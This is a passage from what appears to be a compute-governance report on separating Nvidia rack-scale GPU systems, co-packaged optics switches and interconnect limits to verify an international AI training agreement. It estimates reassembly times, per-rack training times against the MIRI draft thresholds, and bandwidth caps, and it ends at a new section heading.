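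Trays in long-term storage also need some care. Lenovo warns that the nitrogen pressure in a tray falls over time and advises technicians to record it. Doing this for 12,501 trays would be a steady but small job. If the agreement gave the job to inspectors, they would have a routine reason to visit the storage site and handle each tray, and they would soon notice if one were missing.

Most of these obstacles are small because Nvidia designed the racks for quick repair. Operators lose money when a rack is idle, so they want blind-mate connectors, spare trays and automatic tests. These features also shorten reassembly, and nobody who sells or rents the racks has a commercial reason to make it slower.

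### How this compares with building a cluster

Published build times provide only a rough check. CoreWeave's *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* says that the company brought up its GB300 racks "in a matter of weeks", including the time to connect them to its own software. Finke puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre at about four months, which presumably covers power and cooling as well as the computers.

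A separated cluster would already have its building, power, cooling and software, so putting it back together should take less time than either of these. The estimate of four days to two weeks fits that, but the comparison cannot confirm it because neither source gives the time spent fitting trays. It does suggest that the estimate isn't far too low, since a company that can bring up unfamiliar racks in weeks should be able to restore familiar ones in days if it has enough people.

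### The cable-free Vera Rubin tray

The Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's successor to the GB300, has cable-free compute trays. Jensen Huang claims that this cuts the assembly time of a compute tray from two hours to five minutes (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026). Nvidia credits the saving to the lack of fans and hoses as well as cables. CoreWeave claims that the new trays make assembly 90 times faster than with Blackwell, but Huang's figures give a factor of 24, so the two probably refer to different jobs. CoreWeave announced the first fully validated Vera Rubin rack only on 1 June 2026, and there is little independent evidence yet about how the trays behave in service.

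Huang's claim is about building a tray from its parts, which is mostly factory work, so we can infer little from it about how long it takes to slide a finished tray into a rack. According to Chu and colleagues, the tray keeps the same NVLink connectors in the same place at the back. The rack has 36 switch chips, four to a tray, so it still has nine switch trays. The estimate for storing and returning switch trays should therefore stay almost the same, as long as the cooling work is similar.

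Repairs could get faster, however. Chu and colleagues say cables were the main point of failure in assembling GB200 and GB300 trays. A Vera Rubin tray consists of ten modules that plug into one another, so a technician with spares could replace a damaged module instead of sending the whole tray away. Damage in storage would then delay a violator even less.

The new tray also has another part that inspectors could remove. Its network cards have moved from the top of the GPU boards to four modules at the front, which Nvidia calls Orchid. Each module holds two cards and the sockets for two transceivers, and without these modules a tray has no scale-out ports. A 1,389-rack cluster has about 100,000 modules, and it isn't clear whether technicians can pull them while the tray stays in the rack. If they can't, the work would be closer to removing every compute tray.

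Inspectors would also have to handle the BlueField-4, a module at the front that carries up to 800 gigabits a second of ordinary network traffic. That is 32 times the rate at which the MIRI draft treats servers as networked. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace this module with their own design or a plain network card, so inspectors would find different hardware at different sites. Still, a violator would find it harder to replace stored Orchid modules than stored transceivers, because Orchid modules depend on a network card that only Nvidia makes.

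## What does co-packaged optics make inseparable?

Co-packaged optics moves the conversion between electricity and light from a plug-in module at the edge of a network switch into the package that holds the switch chip. The new switches would therefore have no pluggable transceivers to collect under an agreement. Technicians can still unplug the fibres and the lasers, and the racks that hold the accelerators stay as they were. The co-packaged switches that Nvidia announced in 2025 are separate boxes in the scale-out network.

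### How a pluggable transceiver works

The chip inside a conventional switch sends each signal across 14 to 16 inches of circuit board or copper wire to the front panel, according to Nvidia's *A New Era in Data Center Networking*. There it enters a transceiver, which sits in a metal socket called a cage. A digital signal processor inside the transceiver corrects the distortion the signal picked up on the way. A modulator then varies the brightness of a laser beam to match the signal, and the beam leaves through the fibre. For incoming signals, a detector turns the light into current, which the processor cleans up.

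Each transceiver carries several lanes, or parallel streams of data. Nvidia's 1.6-terabit module has eight lanes of 200 gigabits a second, each with its own laser (*Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*, 2025, by Shainer, who runs Nvidia's networking business). The module draws 33.5 watts, according to Nvidia's *800Gbps XDR (200G-PAM4) Transceivers, Copper Cables, and Fiber Parts List*. The signal processor uses more than half the power in a module of this kind.

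Engineers need that processor mainly because the copper in front of it degrades the signal. Nvidia puts the loss along that copper at 22 decibels, so less than 1% of the signal's power arrives. Over the few millimetres in a co-packaged switch, the loss is about 4 decibels, and 40% arrives. Nvidia's advertised "63× better signal integrity" is just the ratio between those two power levels. With so little damage to repair, Nvidia could leave the processor out.

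### Moving the optics beside the switch chip

In a co-packaged switch, optical engines do the work of transceivers. Each engine consists of an electronic chip and a photonic chip, which guides light through channels in silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stacks the two so closely that nobody can separate them.

Nvidia's engines use micro-ring modulators. A straight channel carries laser light past a ring-shaped one. If a whole number of wavelengths fits around the ring, the ring draws light out of the straight channel and little gets past. A small voltage changes the wavelength that fits, which lets more light through. By switching among four levels of brightness about 100 billion times a second, one ring can send 200 gigabits a second. Rings are much smaller than older modulators, so many can fit in one package. Heat also shifts the wavelength that fits, and Nvidia lists this sensitivity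 among the manufacturing problems it had to solve with TSMC.

The rings only shape light, which comes from an external laser source, a removable module on the front of Nvidia's switch. Fibres inside the switch carry the light to the engines. Nvidia puts the lasers at the front because they are the parts most likely to fail, and repeated heating and cooling ages them faster. An operator can replace a bad module without opening the switch.

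### Counting the parts of a Quantum-X switch

Nvidia's Quantum-X Photonics Q3450 is an InfiniBand switch that moves 115.2 terabits a second through 144 ports of 800 gigabits each. It has four switch chips. Around each chip sit six optical subassemblies, and each subassembly holds three engines of 1.6 terabits a second, so the switch has

4 × 6 × 3 = 72 engines, and 72 × 1.6 = 115.2 terabits a second.

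The pluggable version, the Q3400, has the same capacity and the same 144 ports, which it serves through 72 cages, each holding a 1.6-terabit transceiver. Each engine in the new switch therefore replaces one transceiver in the Q3400.

Co-packaged optics reduces the number of lasers. The 72 transceivers have eight lasers each, one per lane, for a total of 576. In the Q3450, each laser feeds the four lanes of one port, so the switch needs only 144. Nvidia puts them in 18 modules of eight.

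Nvidia also sells a family of Ethernet switches, Spectrum-X Photonics, built on a different switch chip. The smaller model has one chip. The larger has four, which together move 409.6 terabits a second and need 64 laser modules.

| | Q3400 (pluggable) | Q3450 (Quantum-X Photonics) | Spectrum-X Photonics, one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network type | InfiniBand | InfiniBand | Ethernet |
| Capacity, terabits a second | 115.2 | 115.2 | 102.4 |
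| Ports of 800 gigabits | 144 | 144 | 128 |
| Optical parts that pull out at the front | 72 transceivers | 18 laser modules | 16 laser modules |
| Lasers | 576 | 144 | 128 |
| How the optics attach to the switch | Plugged into cages | Socketed, inside the switch | Soldered, inside the switch |
| Takes copper network cables | Yes | No | No |

### Soldered and socketed engines

The two families differ in how firmly the optics are attached. On Spectrum-X, Nvidia solders 32 optical engines directly onto the base that carries the switch chip. Fibres reach the engines through a detachable connector, so the factory can attach the fibres last. An inspector would gain little from detaching the fibres inside the switch, because their outer ends can be unplugged at the front panel.

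The Quantum-X subassemblies plug into sockets instead, which Nvidia says supports maintenance in the field. A technician could in principle pull out all 24 and leave the switch chips behind, but this looks like a job for Nvidia or its factory partners. The fibres enter the engines through an airtight seal, and the whole assembly shares one liquid cooling system. Nvidia's list of replacement parts for the switch includes a fan, mounting rails and the laser module, but no subassembly. In *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, Lambda, which rents out Nvidia hardware, describes everything in the optical path except the lasers as "inside the sealed package".

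In both families, inspectors could take the fibres, the laser modules or the whole switch. Taking a co-packaged switch would also remove its optics, while taking a pluggable switch would leave the government with transceivers it could use in another switch.

### What would removing the lasers achieve?

Every port on a Q3450 depends on one laser, so a switch without its 18 laser modules can't send anything. It could still receive, because the servers' transceivers have their own lasers, but the GPUs would get no data back. Inspectors would have to collect every module, because one left behind would light eight ports, which together carry 6.4 terabits a second, or 256 times the MIRI draft's threshold for links between servers.

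Co-packaged switches have one advantage for inspectors. If inspectors removed the transceivers from a pluggable switch, an operator could plug copper cables into the empty cages and connect machines two or three metres away. The Q3450 has no cages, and Nvidia confirms that it accepts only fibre.

Removing a laser module is quick. In Nvidia's replacement procedure, the technician releases the latch with a small extraction tool, pulls the module out and covers its end. Refitting takes longer because dirt on the connector can spoil the light path. The technician photographs both connector faces with a special microscope, cleans them if necessary and checks again, up to two or three times, before inserting the module. The switch can stay on during the replacement, but it should not run for more than 30 minutes with a module missing. An operator who put the lasers in storage would therefore have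 to shut the switch down.

The lasers are also Class 4, the most hazardous class, and can injure eyes and skin. Nvidia tells customers to call its representatives instead of servicing the modules themselves, although the same manual gives the detailed steps. For early samples of the Spectrum-X switch, Nvidia allows only its own certified staff to do the work. A government could ignore these rules, as it could the rules on NVL72 trays.

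The 100,000-GPU cluster of the earlier estimate needs three layers of switches, with five switches for every 144 GPUs (two in the bottom layer, two in the middle and one at the top). That is about 3,470 switches with 62,500 laser modules. If removing each module takes one to three minutes, 400 technicians working ten hours a day could pull them all in less than a day. Refitting them with inspection and cleaning might take five to fifteen minutes per module, or one to four days in total. These times are guesses, and a violator who skipped the cleaning and accepted some bad links could finish in under a day.

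Storing whole switches would take longer to reverse. Technicians would have to reconnect each switch's power, liquid cooling and 144 fibres. One page of Nvidia's manual instead gives 72 two-port connectors, which would halve the fibre work. If refitting a switch takes two people 20 to 60 minutes, as with a tray, and each fibre takes one to three minutes, the same 400 technicians would need three to eight days.

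### Could a violator replace stored lasers?

An operator that prepared in advance could probably hide a stock of laser modules, and more easily than the equivalent pluggable transceivers. The modules are about as small as transceivers, and the cluster would need 62,500 of them, compared with 250,000 switch-side transceivers in a pluggable network of the same size. Operators also have good reason to keep spares, because lasers are the part that fails.

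Laser modules have fewer sources than transceivers, though, because Nvidia approves only its own modules for its switches. Nvidia names Lumentum, Sumitomo and Coherent as its partners for the laser assemblies. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* reports that, for the Ethernet switch, Lumentum makes the laser chips and TFC Communication, a Chinese company, builds them into modules. A state that could call on any of these firms might get modules made without Nvidia.

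The laser modules follow ELSFP, an industry format that competing switches also use. The format standardizes the socket, but one maker's laser may still not work in another's switch, because the light must have the right wavelength and power. It is uncertain whether even Nvidia's own switches can share modules. Nvidia said that Spectrum-X would use the same laser module as Quantum-X, but the manuals now specify different cleaning adapters for the two.

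A violator could also replace the disabled switches with pluggable ones. Both types use the same fibres, and Nvidia sells transceivers that it labels as interoperable with co-packaged switches. Rebuilding the full network would take about 3,470 switches and 250,000 transceivers, which is a large purchase to conceal, but a tenth as many would be enough for a useful partial cluster. An agreement would therefore have to count both types of switch.

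### What stays at the server end

In the co-packaged switches announced in 2025, the optics are integrated with the switch but not with the GPUs. The other end of each fibre still plugs into an ordinary transceiver on a compute tray. Nvidia's installation manual lists an 800-gigabit module for this connection among the parts for a Q3450 network, and Nvidia's table of compatible connectors shows the same kinds of transceiver socket on the network cards whether the switch is pluggable or co-packaged. The situation would be different if optics were built into the NVLink network or onto the GPUs themselves, but these switches do neither.

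Our 100,000-GPU cluster would keep about 100,000 transceivers at its servers, plus those on the storage cards, even with co-packaged switches. Lambda estimates that a data centre with 128,000 GPUs and pluggable switches has about 655,000 transceivers across its switching fabric, or about five per GPU, and says that co-packaged optics removes them "entirely". In a three-layer network, the route from a GPU to the top crosses three links, which have six ends. Five are at switches, and the sixth is at the server, where the transceiver stays.

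Inspectors could therefore ignore the new switches and cut the network at the rack, as they would with pluggable switches, by pulling the 108 transceivers at the front of each NVL72. That would also fit the MIRI draft better, because its threshold applies to the links between servers.

If the server-end transceivers stayed in place, a violator could work around the missing switches by running fibres directly between racks, using 36 of each rack's 72 scale-out ports for each of two neighbours. The racks would then form a ring, and software can average gradients around a ring while NVLink spreads the data within each rack. Each pair of neighbours would have 3.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth in each direction. The operator would have to adapt its software, and a broken link would be harder to route around, but it would not need any of the stored parts. If an agreement required storing only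 switches or lasers, inspectors would still need to check where the fibres from each rack go.

### Makers' claims and the case for buying

How soon inspectors would encounter switches with co-packaged optics depends on whether operators want them, and almost all the published evidence in their favor comes from sellers and early customers. In 2025 Nvidia claimed that co-packaged optics used 3.5 times less power than transceivers and were ten times more resilient. On its current page, Nvidia claims five times less power and 15 times higher reliability. It compares 25 watts per port for pluggable optics with 5 watts for co-packaged optics, but its own 1.6-terabit transceiver works out to only about 17 watts per 800-gigabit port. The 25-watt figure must include something besides that module or refer to a different one.

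The saving on a whole switch is smaller because the switch chips draw power too. Lambda gives 3.95 kilowatts for the Q3450 and 7.0 for a standard switch, a cut of 44%. In a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, which needs 216 switches, this frees 658 kilowatts. An operator short of electricity could use that power to run about 470 more GPUs, or 4.5%, if its cooling and floor space allowed it. This gives the operator a real incentive to choose co-packaged optics, but not an overwhelming one.

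Using a quarter as many lasers would cut laser failures by a factor of four if each laser failed as often as before. The rest of the claimed improvement depends on each laser lasting longer and on having fewer other parts to fail. Lambda has reported some supporting evidence from its benchmarks, in which the co-packaged optics ran at a median of 36°C, against 51°C for pluggable modules. Cooler parts generally last longer. Throughput was the same, and latency was 3.8% lower within a rack and 10.1% lower across a pod, the largest group it tested. But Lambda is an early customer that Nvidia promotes, and the announcement includes no failure counts. No independent group seems to have tested the reliability claim, which would take months of operation across thousands of links.

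Nvidia also claims that networks with co-packaged switches are 1.3 times faster to deploy because technicians have fewer parts to fit. If so, they would also be faster to reassemble.

### How far the switches have spread

Large-scale use began only in late 2026. On 1 June, Converge Digest's *Lambda Evaluates NVIDIA Quantum-X Photonics CPO Switch* (2026) reported that Lambda was still evaluating the Q3450. Lambda's account describes its unit as an engineering sample, and a copy of Nvidia's manual lists the switch as a prototype. By 16 November, Lambda had connected more than 10,000 GB300 GPUs in Quebec with these switches. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the companies call it the first large-scale deployment to run production AI workloads. If the network follows Lambda's published plan for 10,368 GPUs, it has about 216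 switches and 3,900 laser modules, few enough for a team of 20 to remove in a day.

Nvidia has moved the Ethernet version, Spectrum-X Photonics, into full production to serve its Vera Rubin racks, and StorageReview lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Oracle, Microsoft, IBM and Nebius among the early adopters. Volumes are not yet large. According to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, the market analysts TrendForce found in July 2026 that Nvidia was shipping to selected partners. They expected the yield of optical engines and the capacity for advanced packaging to limit growth. While those limits last, a violator would struggle to replace stored co-packaged switches with new ones.

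Broadcom, Nvidia's main competitor in switch chips, has been making limited shipments of a 51.2-terabit co-packaged switch called Bailly. Broadcom (2026) planned to show its third-generation co-packaged switch, TH6-Davisson, at an Open Compute Project summit in October. Other firms, including Celestica, build complete switches around the Broadcom chip. ServerNews' *64 порта на 1,6 Тбит/с и СЖО* describes Celestica's, which moves 102.4 terabits a second and has 16 laser modules on its front panel that operators can swap while it runs. Nvidia's one-chip Ethernet switch has the same capacity and number of modules. Because the lasers are removable in both companies' designs, inspectors could probably use much the same procedure for either.

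Pluggable optics will not disappear soon. NVIDIA and Cisco have announced plans for a new pluggable format, USFP, for both switches and the network cards in servers. Cisco says one reason is to keep the serviceability of pluggable modules. The first USFP modules would have 16 lanes of 400 gigabits a second, or 6.4 terabits a second each. That is four times the capacity of NVIDIA's largest current transceiver and as much as one of its laser modules now supports. A cluster with the same total bandwidth would need about 62,500 switch-side modules with either pluggable or co-packaged optics.

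## What could a rack still train if it were cut off from other racks?

If inspectors unplugged every fibre between racks, a single GB300 rack could still reach 10^24 operations, the point at which the MIRI draft bans training, in about five months. A training run the size of those at frontier companies would take it more than a century. Cutting the links between racks is therefore a strong obstacle to training the largest models, but a weak one near the draft's limit. How weak depends on the rack's real speed, which is lower than the figure usually quoted.

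### Working out the training time

The time a training run takes is

T = C / (P × u).

C is the number of operations in the run, P is the hardware's peak speed in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the hardware sustains during training.

A utilisation of 40% is realistic for large runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses published details of how Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to estimate utilisation. Meta's cluster, which works out to 16,384 H100s, processed about 2.6 million tokens a second. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the cluster performed about 6.3 × 10^18 operations a second, or 39% of its peak. A rack working alone might achieve somewhat higher utilisation, because most of its traffic would stay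 on NVLink.

The peak speed is less certain. Raffi and colleagues list a GB300 rack at 360 PFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers (one PFLOP/s is a quadrillion operations a second). This is probably the "sparse" figure, which assumes that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. Ordinary training can't rely on that, so the "dense" figure is the relevant one.

The evidence for this comes from Nvidia's figures for 4-bit numbers, in StorageReview's *NVIDIA GTC 2026*. Each GPU in a GB300 rack reaches 20 PFLOP/s in inference but only 10 in training. Speed roughly halves each time the numbers double in length, so at 16 bits these become 5 and 2.5 PFLOP/s per GPU, or 360 and 180 for the rack. The figure from Raffi and colleagues matches inference. For training, 180 PFLOP/s is the safer number, and it gives

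10^24 / (1.8 × 10^17 × 0.4) = 1.39 × 10^7 seconds, or 161 days.

At 60% utilisation the same run would take 107 days. With the 360 figure and 40% utilisation it would take 80 days, which is also roughly how long a rack training entirely in 8-bit numbers would take.

For comparison, frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A 90-day run on 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. The paper also reports that the largest runs grow more than fourfold each year, so the biggest runs of 2026 are probably larger.

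The table gives the time each piece of hardware would need on its own, at 40% utilisation.

| Hardware | Number format | Dense peak, PFLOP/s | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 16-bit | 7.9 | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| GB300 compute tray (four GPUs) | 16-bit | 10 | 7.9 years | 79 years | 790 years | 2,400 years |
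| GB300 rack | 16-bit | 180 | 161 days | 4.4 years | 44 years | 130 years |
| GB300 rack | 4-bit | 720 | 40 days | 1.1 years | 11 years | 33 years |
| Vera Rubin rack | 4-bit | 2,520 | 11 days | 115 days | 3.1 years | 9.4 years |

In the table, the eight-GPU server takes ten years to reach 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues' figures work out to four years because they correspond to H100s running at full 16-bit speed the whole time.

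The 4-bit rows show the best case for a violator, because 4-bit numbers are less precise and it is uncertain how much of a large training run can use them without harming the model. StorageReview lists no 16-bit speed for the Vera Rubin rack, and the halving rule may not hold for a chip designed around 4-bit arithmetic. The two racks can be compared directly at 4 bits, where the Vera Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300.

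Using lower-precision numbers would not help a violator stay under the MIRI draft's limits. Inspectors would count either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a trillion trillion 4-bit operations would count in full.

### What those times mean

A frontier-sized run of 10^26 operations would take one rack 44 years, while the 1,389 racks of the 100,000-GPU cluster, connected and running at the same utilisation, would finish it in about 12 days. The separated racks could each train a small model, but those models would not add up to one large one. Reassembling the cluster would take an estimated four days to two weeks, so for a run of this size separation could roughly double the breakout time of a party that had everything else ready.

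Cutting racks off from each other would do less to prevent smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both models came out in 2025 and were near the frontier at the time. A GB300 rack training at 16 bits would need 1.8 years to match DeepSeek-R1's total. A Vera Rubin rack would need 46 days if it could train entirely at 4 bits.

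These training times also shrink as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year, which is partly why they propose restrictions on AI research. If that trend continued for two years, training a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would take about 4.4 × 10^23 operations, or 71 days on one GB300 rack at 16 bits.

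A violator would probably start from an existing model. The MIRI draft sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations for further training of such models. A GB300 rack could reach that ceiling in 16 days. It could reach 10^22 operations, the level above which training needs approval, in about 39 hours.

A single modern rack has enough memory to train a large model. Training requires space for the model, its gradient and some running averages, which together take perhaps four to eight times as much memory as the model alone. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, so training it would need roughly 3 to 6.5 terabytes. A Vera Rubin rack has about 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory. A server with eight H100s can't even run this model at 16 bits, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Disconnecting the network in a hall of NVL72 racks therefore leaves units that can each train a large model, which was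 not true of the older eight-GPU servers.

### One rack against the MIRI threshold

Scher and colleagues compare other chips with the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s by multiplying each chip's dense speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 15,824. A GPU in a GB300 rack does 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a score of 40,000, so it counts as about 2.5 H100s. The whole rack counts as 182 H100s, or 11 times the threshold.

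Counted the same way, a Vera Rubin rack is equivalent to about 637 H100s, or 40 times the threshold. Two of its GPUs would be enough to exceed the threshold.

Cutting the cables between racks would therefore turn one large regulated cluster into many smaller ones, each still well above the draft's threshold for regulation. Inspectors would have to keep monitoring what every rack does. This is consistent with the draft, which uses the threshold to decide which chips inspectors monitor and doesn't treat everything below it as harmless. A government could not justify ending inspections by disconnecting its racks.

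Separating the trays as well would bring only one generation, the GB300, below the threshold. A GB300 compute tray is worth about ten H100s, and its four GPUs have 1,152 gigabytes of memory against a limit of 1,280, so a single tray would fall just below the threshold, though trays left in the same hall would still count together. A Vera Rubin tray has the same amount of memory but counts as about 35 H100s, more than twice the compute limit.

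### The Fixed Set

Some researchers have proposed agreements that control groups of connected chips as units. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, introduced the idea in 2024 under the name Fixed Set. The maker assembles a fixed number of chips into a pod, where they communicate at full speed but have only a very slow connection to anything outside. An owner could run models on each pod but could not efficiently join many pods to train a large model.

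O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which each chip is authorised in advance to connect only with the other chips in its pod. The chips test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as new firmware or an extra chip, and shut down if they find any. An alternative is to cap the number of chips that each chip can exchange data with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and only a regulator can change the cap.

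An NVL72 rack already has part of what the Fixed Set requires, since its 72 GPUs form one fast group and the GB300's NVLink can't extend beyond the rack. Only the network ports at the front keep the rack from being a closed pod, and closing them off would require sealed hardware or inspectors.

Repairs are a practical difficulty. O'Gara and colleagues note that a noticeable share of chips and network parts in large clusters fail, so a pod has to allow for replacements. They leave open how to authorise a new chip securely. Repairing an NVL72 would usually mean replacing a whole tray, adding four new GPUs at once. An inspector who had to approve each swap in a large hall could be busy.

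*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes this kind of restriction as narrower than limiting who can buy chips, but warns that it could also affect other workloads. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects fixed sets of chips to bring only modest near-term benefits, which may shrink quickly as developers learn to train with less communication.

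In 2022, the United States restricted chip sales to China partly according to how fast a chip could exchange data with others. *Where the Chips Fall*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that officials put too much weight on this speed. Manufacturers could understate it or sell chips whose speed buyers could adjust after purchase. Officials also underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. Both problems came from relying on a specification on paper. Inspectors who can see the cables would be harder to fool, but they would need to be on site.

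### How low would the limit have to be?

Scher and Thiergart adapted the Fixed Set to cover chips already in data centres. Their proposal limits the data rate between pods with network equipment, which inspectors check in person and with cameras. They rate its feasibility as high and expect it to take less than two years. They say unplugging cables would also work but might not be a good long-term solution.

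One illustrative limit is based on figures for Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s. During training, each pod has to send and receive a gradient of about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, Meta's figure is 5,000 input tokens a second on 16 GPUs, which would be 40,000 on 128 if throughput scales linearly. At 17 bits per token, the pod needs 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than in training.

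They suggest a limit much closer to the inference figure. They assume future training methods might cut the traffic by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes a second. To make even such training about 100 times slower, they set the limit at one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. This leaves inference with a margin of less than half, though they expect operators could compress tokens a great deal.

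Loading a model would be the main inconvenience. Copying Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 125 kilobytes a second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting the pod use a fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

Pod size matters as much as the limit. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips because inference becomes more efficient as groups grow to roughly that size. They say about ten chips would be enough to hold some of the best models of 2024. A 128-chip pod is more useful to its owner than a ten-chip pod, but it can also train a model about 13 times as fast on its own. With 128 H100s at 40% utilisation, a pod could reach 10^24 operations in about 230 days.

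Nvidia has in effect already made this choice with its NVL72 racks. A GB300 rack is equivalent to about 1.4 of their pods, and a Vera Rubin rack to about five. An agreement could still define a smaller pod, but inspectors would then have to cut NVLink inside each rack.

Scher and Thiergart say their limits would be easy to reverse, and they see this as both a benefit and a weakness. If researchers later found a way to train large models safely, operators could restore the network quickly, but so could a government that left the agreement. Storing the removed parts elsewhere would address this weakness.

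### The 2026 test

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, July 2026) reports a small test of the idea on real GPUs. Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised the project. The test used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, joined by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each server had two A100s, an Nvidia GPU older than the H100. Software on each server recorded its network traffic every 15 seconds, and the researchers averaged the readings over five minutes.

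The training tests ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, for 400 steps across all four GPUs, and then a smaller model of a different design. The inference tests ran three models that produced text, images and five-second videos. The two servers exchanged about 1 gigabyte a second during training, 100,000 times the rate of about 10 kilobytes a second during text inference. In other training runs the traffic reached 2 to 3 gigabytes a second.

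They found that a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. All three kinds of inference stayed below the limit, but image generation reached about 700 kilobytes a second in bursts, so a busier image service could exceed it. Loading a model onto the GPUs did exceed it, and they suggest exceptions for rare, one-way transfers.

The limit would need to be higher for a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the traffic of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on a unit of 72 GPUs. In training, the unit would send about 1.3 terabytes and receive the same amount at every step, or roughly 270 gigabytes a second in total if a step takes ten seconds. In inference, at up to 10,000 tokens a second per GPU and two bytes per token, it would need about 1.4 megabytes a second. That is more than the limit from their test and 11 times the limit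 that Scher and Thiergart suggested. Operators could compress the tokens, or negotiators could raise the limit. Even if the limit were 10 megabytes a second, the estimated training traffic would be 27,000 times higher.

Inference for AI agents could be a bigger problem, because the test did not include the stored context that agents reload at every turn. By Wu and colleagues' figures, that traffic for a single H100 working at full speed would be about 22,000 times the limit from the test. Nobody seems to have measured what avoiding it would cost operators.

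Sarbakysh and Moskvin also acknowledge that their four GPUs were a poor stand-in for a production cluster, and that the links inside each server were about 20 times slower than in better-equipped servers of the same generation. They call their monitor "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator could falsify the readings. They didn't test research experiments, which use a large share of AI companies' chips, or scientific work such as weather simulation. Limits of this kind are less effective against training methods that need little communication and against reinforcement learning, in which most of the computation is inference.

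For rack-scale systems, the most important weakness is that limiting communication between units does not restrict training within a unit. The unit in the test was a server with two A100s, which could not train anything of concern in a reasonable time. In a hall of GB300 racks, each unit would have 72 much faster GPUs.

Removing the switch trays and applying the limit to each compute tray would shrink the unit to four GPUs. A tray would take about 290 days to reach the 10^23 ceiling for existing models, compared with 16 days for the rack, and nearly eight years to reach 10^24. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a tray's inference traffic would be at most about 80 kilobytes a second, which is below even the stricter limit.

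However, users would lose some of the hardware's benefit. DeepSeek-R1 at 16 bits takes up about 1.3 terabytes, slightly more than a GB300 tray's GPU memory, so an operator would have to compress the model to run it on one tray. Larger models might not fit at all, and models that did fit would probably run less efficiently than on a full rack. Negotiators would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of making a single unit 18 times slower at training.

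## Are other and later systems harder to take apart?

Most systems on sale in late 2026 are no harder to take apart than an NVL72 rack. Google's and Huawei's are easier to divide, because they extend their scale-up networks across many racks with optical fibre, which a technician can unplug by hand. Copper wires reach only about a metre at today's speeds, which pushes makers towards tighter designs. To build a larger scale-up network, a maker must either fit more accelerators into one rack or replace some of the copper with fibre. Nvidia plans systems of both kinds, but neither is on sale yet.

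### The one-metre limit

In the newest racks, each pair of copper wires carries 224 gigabits a second, of which about 200 are useful data. Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, put the reach of passive copper at about one metre at this speed, and at tens of centimetres if the speed doubles again. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, give nearly the same figure. Both papers argue for optics, and Madhavan presents the work for Lightmatter, which sells optical interconnects. But the limit is consistent with Nvidia's rack, where cables average about 62 centimetres.

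Active copper cables, which contain chips that clean up the signal, can reach about three metres. That is enough to join neighbouring racks, but the cables use more power and take up just as much space.

Makers have avoided optics inside the rack mainly because of power. Kohli and Teissier estimate that a whole link uses 5 picojoules per bit with passive copper, about 8 with co-packaged optics and 13.5 with pluggable transceivers. The GPUs and switches in a GB200 rack can exchange 1,037 terabits a second, counting both directions. At full load that would take 5.2 kilowatts over copper, 8.3 over co-packaged optics and 14 over pluggable transceivers. (Patel and colleagues' 2024 estimate for pluggable transceivers was 19.4 kilowatts because they assumed less efficient ones.) Co-packaged optics would therefore use only about 3 kilowatts more than copper, in a rack that already uses 120.

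The demand for larger scale-up networks comes partly from inference. Madhavan and colleagues simulated how long a cluster takes to process a prompt before it starts to answer. They compared Nvidia's copper-linked GPUs with versions nobody has built, which had optical links, four times the bandwidth and up to 1,152 GPUs in one scale-up network. For a model similar to DeepSeek-R1 on the GPUs used in a GB300 rack, the optical version was 2.2 to 2.9 times faster. Each figure is the best result from a range of cluster or batch sizes, so the usual gain would be smaller.

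If the gains are real, separating the hardware would affect users more. Cutting the links between racks has little effect on users as long as each model runs inside one rack. Once companies serve models across several racks, cutting those links would slow the models' answers.

### Kyber

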